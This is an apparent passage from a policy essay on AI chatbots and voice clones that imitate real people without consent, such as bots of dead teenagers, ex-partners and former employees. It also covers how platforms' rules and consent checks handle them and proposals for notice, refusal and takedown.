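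On the day Brian Crecente posted about the bot, Character.AI announced that it was deleting it. By then the bot had received 69 inquiries, The Daily Dot reported, compared with more than 20 million for some popular characters. It had caused distress even though few people used it. Jennifer's father wrote to the company demanding that it block any future characters based on her, since deleting one doesn't stop a user from making another.

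Hers wasn't the only bot of a dead teenager on the site. Fortune (2025) reports that the BBC had found bots of Molly Russell, who took her own life at 14 after viewing suicide-related content online, and Brianna Ghey, whom two teenagers murdered when she was 16. A foundation in Molly's memory called the bots "sickening". Fortune also reports on bots of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old whose mother was suing Character.AI over his suicide. The family's lawyers said the company was adding insult to injury.

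These harms fall on relatives, not on the person simulated, who can't find out. They are among the best documented because the families chose to speak. Relatives don't always react this way. Jessica Pereira's family had mixed feelings about the simulation of her, but they heard about it from Joshua Barbeau, whom they knew. Qiao Renliang's father was objecting to a stranger's video, and Crecente learned of his daughter's bot from an automated email and didn't recognise its creator's username. A handful of cases can't show which difference mattered most, but hearing about a replica from someone who loved your daughter must be easier than coming across it.

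### Replicas at work in 2026

Li Yao, a former video editor, discovered after resigning that her old company was using an AI clone of her voice in its advertisements without her consent. According to Caixin Global's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026), she spends her evenings searching for videos that use her voice and reporting them, but new advertisements soon replace the deleted ones. The clone harms her even if nobody thinks worse of her, because it takes up her time and keeps her tied to an employer she chose to leave.

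Her case is the clearest of the year involving an employer, though it rests on a press account and no court has ruled on it. Other cases are vaguer. One internet user said their company had made them train an AI on their skills before dismissing them, but Chen (2026), in *Digital avatars spark debates over human rights, ethics and job security*, notes that the claim is unverified. Chen also describes a post in which the replica of a former employee introduced itself and offered to answer questions from that person's old documents. A commenter found this "spine-chilling" and imagined a digital ghost stuck in the office, working for the boss for free. The personnel specialist in Shandong who enjoyed having a replica, however, had been asked first.

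Workers may change their behavior even if nobody has simulated them. Within a week of colleague.skill becoming famous, another developer released anti-distillation.skill, which rewrites a worker's documents into correct but useless statements while the worker keeps the real knowledge private. The tool drew more than 4 million views, according to Caixin Global, but views don't show how many people used it. If many did, their colleagues would lose useful information because of replicas that might never exist. People might also become more guarded when writing to friends and lovers, though nobody has measured that either.

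### How people react to the idea of a clone

Several of the worries that Olteanu and colleagues list come from *Speculating on Risks of AI Clones to Selfhood and Relationships*, a 2023 study by Patrick Lee, Ning Ma and colleagues. The researchers presented eight imagined scenarios involving AI clones to 20 people of different ages and backgrounds, and asked them how they felt and how the clones might affect their sense of self and their relationships. Some scenarios involved a clone of the participant, and others a clone of someone the participant knew.

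The team named three concerns. The Conversation's *AI clones made from user data pose uncanny risks* explains the first, "doppelganger-phobia", as a fear of the clone and of what someone might do with it. The second was "identity fragmentation", in which people felt that a copy threatened their sense of being one unique person. The third was "living memories", the team's name for clones of people the user already knows, which might misrepresent the person or make the user too attached.

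This is useful evidence about what people object to, but all 20 were reacting to stories. People tend to overestimate how long a bad event will upset them, so their answers may exaggerate how much a real clone would affect them. They could also underestimate it. Florence's victim who feared the grocery store was reacting to something most people wouldn't think of when they imagine being copied.

Later research has mostly looked at clones that people choose to have. *Social Media Clones* (2025) used a workbook of imagined designs to ask people about AI versions of themselves that would handle their social media. Participants saw threats to their authenticity and expected to change their own behavior to match their clones. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) drew on interviews with 16 mental health professionals and six users about chatbots that copy the user for self-help, and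 it treats confusion about one's identity as a risk to design against. An ex who doesn't know about a bot can't become confused by it or adapt to it, but the two studies add evidence that people can find a copy of themselves unsettling even when they control it and it is meant to help them.

The field lacks a study that interviews people who have discovered that a former partner, relative or employer simulated them. Researchers could recruit them through lawyers or stalking charities. The sample would be weighted towards the worst cases, but it would still be better evidence than imagined scenarios.

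### A relationship that has already ended

Suppose Amy learns from a friend that Ben has been talking to a bot of her for six months. Nobody has threatened her, nobody else has seen the chats, and the bot has told Ben nothing he didn't already know. She may still feel that the break-up didn't work, because she stopped talking to him and he kept talking to something that writes like her. She also can't know what the bot has said as her. Ben might show her the logs to reassure her, but reading six months of affectionate messages she never wrote could easily be worse than not knowing.

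This loss of control is the harm most specific to ex-partner bots and the one with the least evidence. Lopez-Cantero's argument about the power to leave explains why it could matter morally, but we can't infer from it how Amy would feel. Some people who discovered such a bot might be flattered, sorry for Ben, or glad that he was bothering a chatbot instead of them. Someone who had left a violent man could be terrified, because the bot would show that he hadn't let go.

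A bot can also change what happens between the two real people. In a TechRadar interview, the therapist Amy Sutton connected ex-partner bots with the bargaining stage of grief, when a user may think that getting it right with the AI version would mean getting it right in real life. A user who thinks this way will probably contact the ex eventually. The ex might then receive a message the user has rehearsed on the bot a dozen times, or an angry one about an affair the bot made up. The *overit* trial found that many people stay in contact with an ex, so users would have plenty of chances to send such messages. But a user who can say everything to a bot may leave the real person alone, which would benefit an ex who never learns of the bot.

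### Why nobody can easily study undiscovered replicas

Most people simulated at home will presumably never find out. Crecente discovered his daughter's bot because it was public and used her full name, which set off his alert, but an ex.skill profile is stored on someone's computer under a codename. Even Li Yao, whose clone appeared in public advertisements, has to search for it by hand.

Researchers have no list of people who have been simulated without knowing it, and could get their names only from the users who made the replicas. If a researcher asks an ex about the effects, the ex learns about the replica and can no longer represent people who don't know. An ethics committee would also be right to ask whether a study should break such news to strangers. The cases that become known are a poor substitute, since they tend to involve public bots, famous or murdered people, and makers who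 wanted an audience.

Researchers could gather indirect evidence by surveying users anonymously about how many people they have simulated, how many of those people know, and whether the users later contacted them. They could also ask members of the public whether they would want to be told if someone simulated them. People who don't know they have been simulated can't be upset by it, so they have no distress to measure, but whether they have been wronged is a philosophical question.

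### Whether an unaware person is wronged

The simplest reason to say no is that nothing in Amy's life has changed. She sleeps as well as before, her friends think the same of her, and her messages are still where they were. If wronging someone requires making their life worse in a way they could notice, Ben hasn't wronged her. In *Privacy and Perfect Voyeurism* (2009), the philosopher Tony Doyle argued that secretly watching someone is not wrong if nobody ever discovers it and the watcher never tells, although it can do grave harm if it comes out. A private bot of Amy intrudes less than that, because Ben isn't watching her.

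Many people find Doyle's conclusion hard to accept. In his 1970 essay *Death*, Thomas Nagel argued that people are unhappy to discover a betrayal because betrayal is bad, and that it would be odd to think it is bad only because discovering it makes them unhappy. A man whose friends despise him behind his back is unfortunate even if they are always polite to his face. If that's right, Amy's ignorance doesn't settle the matter in Ben's favour.

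Someone can also be wronged without being harmed. In Arthur Ripstein's example, from 2006, a stranger lets himself into your house while you are out, takes a nap in your bed and leaves no trace. You are no worse off, but it was for you to decide who slept in your bed. The example works because everybody already agrees whose bed it is, whereas people disagree about who owns Amy's way of talking or the replies she might have given. A defender of private use can therefore accept Ripstein's argument and still deny that Ben has taken anything of hers.

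I think a third argument, from Stanley Benn, works better for replicas, at least in some cases. Benn argued in 1971 that spying wrongs people because it deceives them about the world in which they make choices. Suppose Amy and Ben have a child and still text about school and holidays, and Ben adds each new message to the bot's archive. Amy chooses her words for a co-parent, and might write far less if she knew where they were going. Ben is relying on her ignorance to get that material. If they haven't spoken for years and never will, Benn's argument is much weaker, since Amy isn't making any choices that the bot affects.

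Pistilli and Trevelin point out that consent can only work when people know that someone is using their data. Wang Yegang, a law professor quoted by Chen, lists remedies for people who find themselves replicated, including deletion, an apology and compensation, but people can only seek these if they know about the replica. In Zhou and colleagues' design for colleague.skill, different kinds of profile come with their own "consent assumptions", but when someone building a profile of an ex records such an assumption, the ex has no chance to correct it.

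Defenders can rightly reply that people keep many things from their exes, including diaries and therapy notes, and that secrecy is often just tact. But the bot may not stay secret. By making it, Ben takes a risk with Amy's feelings that she hasn't accepted, even if she is never hurt. How serious the risk is depends on what the bot does. Amy could probably forgive a short-lived bot that he used to say goodbye, but would find a sexual one much harder to forgive.

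If only discovery matters, then the friend who knows about the bot would seem to be the one who harms Amy by telling her about it. Most people would say instead that Ben gave her something to be upset about and the friend only told her the truth. But if the bot was an innocent way for Ben to say goodbye and he has already deleted it, the friend should probably keep quiet.

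## What platforms forbid and what they can check

Amy may never learn about Ben's bot, but the company whose model runs it could still refuse to let it imitate her. A company's terms apply even where the household exemption means data protection law doesn't, and the company can enforce them by closing an account. But the replicas that the largest AI companies forbid are mostly ones that deceive somebody, and Ben's doesn't. The companies also have almost no way to check whether Amy agreed.

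### Rules written against deception

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, forbid using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The rule protects private people as well as celebrities, and its examples are photorealistic images and voices. A text bot might also count as a likeness, but it doesn't confuse Ben, who knows that Amy isn't the one answering. The policies also ban impersonation, listing it with fraud, scams and spam, so OpenAI probably means impersonation that fools others.

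OpenAI's privacy rule fits an ex-partner bot better. It forbids attempts to compromise other people's privacy, which include profiling their "private or sensitive information without their authorization". An ex.skill file on how Amy argues and what upsets her is a profile in the ordinary sense. OpenAI also forbids users to classify people by their personal traits or infer sensitive attributes, and a model may well do both when it infers Amy's emotional patterns from old chats.

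Anthropic's rules matter because ex.skill uses a format that Anthropic introduced. Its *Usage Policy* forbids impersonating real individuals to mislead an audience or to convince people that they are talking to a human. It exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction", which is close to how Krueger and Osler describe deadbot use. The rule on compiling profiles applies to profiles for sale, licensing or disclosure to others, so a private one seems to be allowed. A sexual replica isn't, because Anthropic bans all erotic chats. Users also may not engage in "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". If Ben shouts at the bot for a week, he may break this rule, which protects Claude, without breaking any rule that protects Amy.

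Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bans impersonating an individual, "living or dead", in order to deceive and without explicit disclosure. A deadbot wouldn't break this rule if the whole family knows it's a bot. A Google help page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, lists using someone's image without consent as an example of misuse that the company's software and reviewers look for. A picture of Amy is therefore more clearly protected than her way of texting.

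None of the three companies asks for proof of consent when a user pastes in a chat and tells the model to answer as the other person. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) do require customers to have "express consent and all necessary rights" to reproduce a person's voice with its voice-design tool or their likeness in images and video, but OpenAI mostly has to trust that customers have obtained them.

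OpenAI used to check more in advance. According to the policy's changelog, developers had to register their applications until November 2022, when the company switched to automated and manual monitoring. OpenAI cut off Project December under the older system. A company can assess a named product with a website more easily than it can find and assess Ben's prompt among billions of others.

The complaint routes are of little use to someone in Amy's position, because people can use them only if they have seen something to complain about. People can report a GPT (a customised version of ChatGPT that a user can share) from inside ChatGPT. Anthropic gives an email address for reports of harmful output and has a separate privacy notice for people who aren't its users. Google has a form for people to complain that someone generated their likeness, but it covers only images and videos. To use it,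 they must be at least 18, have a personal Google account and live in a region where Google can verify them by selfie.

### Platforms where users publish characters

Character.AI has a broader rule on paper. *Impersonation Prohibition*, a page on ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, describes a ban on characters that impersonate real people, public or private, without permission. ConductAtlas (2026) found the same guidelines in May and October, but it has withdrawn several other clauses it had published from those guidelines. The ban doesn't depend on a face or voice, so it should apply to a text bot of Amy.

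Such bots are hard to find. Character.AI already forbade impersonation when a user made the bot of Jennifer Crecente, and removed it only after her family complained. The company told the news site Futurism that it takes "swift action" against characters that people report. Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* adds that Character.AI had deleted many bots based on *Harry Potter* and *Game of Thrones* characters, whose copyright belongs to a film studio. Software can search for famous characters' names, but no company has a list of every private person who might object to a bot.

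JanitorAI, a site for role-play chatbots, has the clearest rule on text. Its *Harassment* guideline, last revised in 2026, forbids bots recognisably modelled on private people, even with a slightly different name or a disclaimer. It adds that the "absence of a physical likeness does not make a depiction acceptable". Users also may not post personal conversations without explicit permission. The site allows bots of major celebrities, but not of streamers or influencers. Other companies could easily copy this wording, but to recognise a private person in a bot, moderators would still need help from someone who knows that person.

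Meta told Reuters in 2025 that it forbids "direct impersonation" of public figures in its character tools but allows labeled parodies. Reuters found celebrity bots without labels. Meta's answer was about celebrities, so we can infer little from it about how the company would treat a bot of Amy.

Replika, which Eugenia Kuyda developed after making a chatbot of Roman Mazurenko, lets each user name a companion and write its backstory. Ben could describe Amy in a few lines of backstory. Nobody else would see them, and even if a reviewer did, they would find it hard to tell whether Amy was a real person or an invented character.

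GitHub, which hosts code for tools like ex.skill, forbids users from posting other people's private information. Since 2024 it has also banned projects designed to make sexual images of people without their consent or to spread disinformation with synthetic media. A tool for private text replicas does neither. If Ben put Amy's profile in a public repository, she could complain under the privacy rule, or send a copyright takedown notice if the profile quoted her longer messages.

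| Company | Private people protected? | Text-only imitation | Proof of consent | How an outsider can complain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Banned if deceptive; the privacy rule may also apply | None for text | Report a shared GPT inside ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | Yes | Banned if it misleads someone | None | Email |
| Google | Yes, including the dead | Banned if deceptive | None for text | Form for images and videos only |
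| Character.AI | Yes | Banned without permission | None before publication | Report the character |
| ElevenLabs | Yes | Not applicable | Spoken lines for the best clones; unclear for quick ones | Public form |

### Checking whose voice it is

Consent to a voice clone is easier to check, because the company can ask the speaker to say something. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, does this for its "professional" clones, which require at least half an hour of audio. The user reads lines aloud from the screen, and the company compares that voice with the uploaded recordings. One of Amy's old voice messages wouldn't pass, because it wouldn't contain the right words.

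ElevenLabs lets users make professional clones only of their own voice, even if another person consents to being cloned. Someone who wants to let others use their voice has to make the clone in their own account and then send a private link. A daughter therefore can't make a professional clone of her dead mother's voice, but her mother could have made one and shared it.

ElevenLabs' "instant" clones matter more for ex-partner bots, because they need only one or two minutes of good audio and can be made from ten seconds. ElevenLabs describes the safeguards differently on two of its pages. On one, it says that users of instant clones confirm they have the right and the consent to clone the voice, a less extensive process than the one for professional clones. On the other, *Voice cloning*, it describes a voice check for both types, but concedes that the check can't guarantee that the recording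 belongs to the uploader, only that the uploader was present and took part.

Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, tested six voice-cloning services in a study published in March 2025. At four of them, including ElevenLabs and Lovo (which two voice actors sued), its researchers could clone a voice from a public recording after little more than ticking a box to confirm that they had the right to. Descript and Resemble AI made this harder; Descript, for example, required a recorded statement of consent. Repeating the test would show whether ElevenLabs now requires more for instant clones.

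Famous people can get stronger protection. In January 2024 someone used ElevenLabs to fake a phone message from President Biden to voters in New Hampshire. The company already banned imitations of private people without their consent, GZERO Media reported, and it responded to the fake with a list of "no-go" voices that included candidates for president and prime minister. It can recognise a candidate's voice because recordings are widely available. To protect private people such as Amy in the same way, it would need a recording of each person's voice.

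ElevenLabs can do more after someone has used a clone. It claims it can trace any audio it generates to the user responsible, and its *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) links to a form for people who believe someone has used their voice without consent. If Ben sent Amy's mother a message in Amy's cloned voice, the company could find his account. A text message in Amy's style would be much harder to trace.

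### The audit of 93 services

Shi and DiFranzo wanted to know what people can find out from a replica service's public pages before they trust it or object to it. By the end of April 2026 they had collected 93 services. Of these, 29 simulated dead people, 24 were ordinary online memorials, 17 were for dead pets, 17 were persona or companion platforms, and 6 were tools for generating voices or likenesses.

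Fifty-three of the services relied on the uploader's word. Another 14 emphasised that people could record or create their own replicas while alive, 11 described some form of identity check, 3 worked through contracts with organisations, and 12 were unclear. Only 11 services described a clear process for complaining about impersonation or requesting a replica's removal. Fifty-two had a general reporting process, 12 offered only an email address, and 18 had no visible way to complain.

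The audit found thin information about consent or authority in 82 of the 93 services. That number is high partly because the standard was demanding. A service could count as thin because it didn't explain how it handles family disputes. On the narrower question of how services verify the person simulated, 65 had thin information. The 82 also include all 24 online memorials, most of which are much less likely than a chatbot to attribute new statements to anyone.

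The 23 persona, companion and cloning services are the most relevant to ex-partner bots because they can simulate living people. Fourteen of them gave little information about consent, compared with 51 of the 53 services that simulate dead people. But 18 of the 23 gave little useful information about how to object.

One person did the coding, the searches were mostly in English, and 70 of the 93 services were memorial products of some kind. Shi and DiFranzo repeated the analysis without the 20 services they were least sure about, and the proportions hardly changed. A larger limitation is that they didn't open accounts or send complaints, so a company with a vague web page might still respond quickly to a distressed relative. They suggest that researchers send providers standard objections and deletion requests, then record what each company demands and does, which would be more useful than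 another count of web pages.

### ChatGPT and Apple Messages

On 20 August 2026 OpenAI announced a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and summarise the Apple Messages on a user's Mac, and draft and send replies. It works with iMessages, ordinary texts and RCS, a newer standard that iPhones and Android phones share. According to MacRumors (2026), the plugin needs permission to read the Mac's whole disk and access to contact names and automation tools.

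The user has to approve the installation of OpenAI's Messages plugin and, by default, each message it sends. OpenAI warns against granting permanent approval for sending. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged a fault that lets some tasks turn off the approval prompt.

The other people in the conversations are not asked for approval or notified. Their messages are already stored in readable form on the user's disk, so ChatGPT can read them without Apple's cooperation. Reading them sends nothing through Apple's messaging service that could trigger a warning to the sender. In a group chat, one member can give ChatGPT access to everyone's messages.

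In *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, Sataua (2026) reported for Fortune that, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them and does not index the archive. ChatGPT conversations stay on the Mac by default. If a user stores one in the cloud, any messages in it are stored there too and may affect what ChatGPT remembers about the user.

This account is clearer about storage than about processing. Martin Shelton wrote in a Freedom of the Press Foundation newsletter that OpenAI processes a conversation when someone uses ChatGPT. The newsletter had to correct its first description of the arrangement. The Next Web complained that the release notes didn't specify which parts leave the machine.

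Paul Walsh, a security expert whom Sataua interviewed, compared the plugin to spyware. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout thought that "a little too strong", since users must turn the feature on themselves, but he still saw a significant risk. Shelton pointed out that a contact could always have taken screenshots, and called this "a human trust problem". He is right about a single message, but people usually take screenshots one at a time, and the plugin can search years of messages and report whom the user talks to and about what.

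The plugin gives ChatGPT access to messages but does not simulate anybody. However, Ben could use it to create a replica of Amy without the export, by asking ChatGPT to find everything she wrote about their holidays and then answer him as she would.

It also makes OpenAI's privacy rule harder to interpret. If users may not gather other people's private information without authorisation, a summary of what a friend has confided over ten years looks like a violation, yet OpenAI supplies the tool that makes it. The company presumably thinks that people who search their own inboxes aren't compromising anyone's privacy, but Ben could make the same argument about his bot.

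### Replicas beyond any company's reach

A company can't enforce its rules on a model that runs on somebody else's computer. The licence for Meta's downloadable Llama models forbids impersonating another individual without consent, which is stricter than most online chatbots' rules, but Meta can't see what people do with a downloaded copy. The small Qwen model that Guo and colleagues trained on a volunteer's messages has a standard open-source licence with no rule about impersonation.

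Archives are just as hard to control. A program called macos-messages reads the same database as OpenAI's plugin once the user grants access to the disk. If OpenAI withdrew its plugin, Ben could still extract Amy's messages. A new rule would also not affect copies he had already exported.

Ben could simulate Amy without her messages by asking any chatbot to play a sarcastic nurse who loves cats and never apologises first, much as Closure builds an "ex" from a few answers. The result would resemble Amy less, which weakens her complaint, but it might still affect Ben strongly, as short descriptions affected the mourners in Boulder.

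Even when a company receives the whole chat log, it can't tell from the text whether Amy agreed, because a log from a couple who made the bot together would look the same. The company could, however, use software to detect a chat export followed by an instruction to answer as one of the speakers, then ask the user whether that person knows. This would take little effort, and some users might reconsider. An automatic refusal would be a mistake, because it would also stop a widow with her husband's permission or a woman rehearsing what to say to an abuser. Enforcing it would also require the company to inspect more of the private messages that the rule was supposed to protect.

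### Notice, refusal and takedown

Wellyanto and colleagues propose notifying the other person in a conversation and letting them refuse. This would depend on messaging platforms, because a platform can contact that person and an AI company usually can't. The paper treats notice as the minimum and leaves open whether access should require the person's agreement or only allow them to refuse. Requiring agreement would be hard to apply to old archives, since many of the people in them can't be reached.

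Notifying people when someone gives their messages to a chatbot can do harm. A woman might ask ChatGPT to search a violent partner's texts for evidence, and an automatic alert would tell him what she was doing. Amy might not want to hear, years after leaving Ben, that he spends his evenings talking to a chatbot. Notice makes more sense when someone is about to publish a replica or share it with others, because the person simulated can then try to stop the release.

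Refusing in advance avoids some of these dangers. In April 2025, WhatsApp introduced a setting that stops the people in a chat from exporting it or using its messages with AI features. Amy could have turned this on without knowing Ben's plans. It wouldn't have stopped him from taking screenshots, and few people think about exports while they are happy together. Blocking exports by default would protect more people, but it would obstruct those who need their messages for a court case or want to keep messages from someone who has died.

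Apple could offer a similar setting, but would have trouble enforcing it against software that reads the disk directly. According to The Next Web, there was no obvious way for Apple to block such access without breaking legitimate programs. Shelton wrote that Apple also planned to let Siri work with messages starting in the autumn, so a refusal setting would restrict Apple's own product too.

For replicas that already exist, Wellyanto and colleagues suggest "identity infringement" claims, modelled on the American system in which websites remove material after a copyright complaint. The NO FAKES Act would create a similar system, but only for voices and faces. Such claims would be most useful against public bots. Drew Crecente could have filed one as soon as he found the bot of his daughter, and the company could have acted without reading anyone's private chats.

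It is harder to prove that a bot imitates a real person when it doesn't use their name. Amy would have to show that its messages resemble hers or contain things only she would know, which might mean sending the company more of her messages or confirming the secrets. A takedown system would still be worth having for public bots if the maker of a parody could object.

Text services could adopt the ElevenLabs rule for professional voice clones and let people make replicas only of themselves. Amy would upload her own messages, try the bot, and send Ben a link if she wanted him to have it. The service would first need to remove other people's messages and check that the account was hers. Few people would do this for an ex, but a dying parent might do it for their children.
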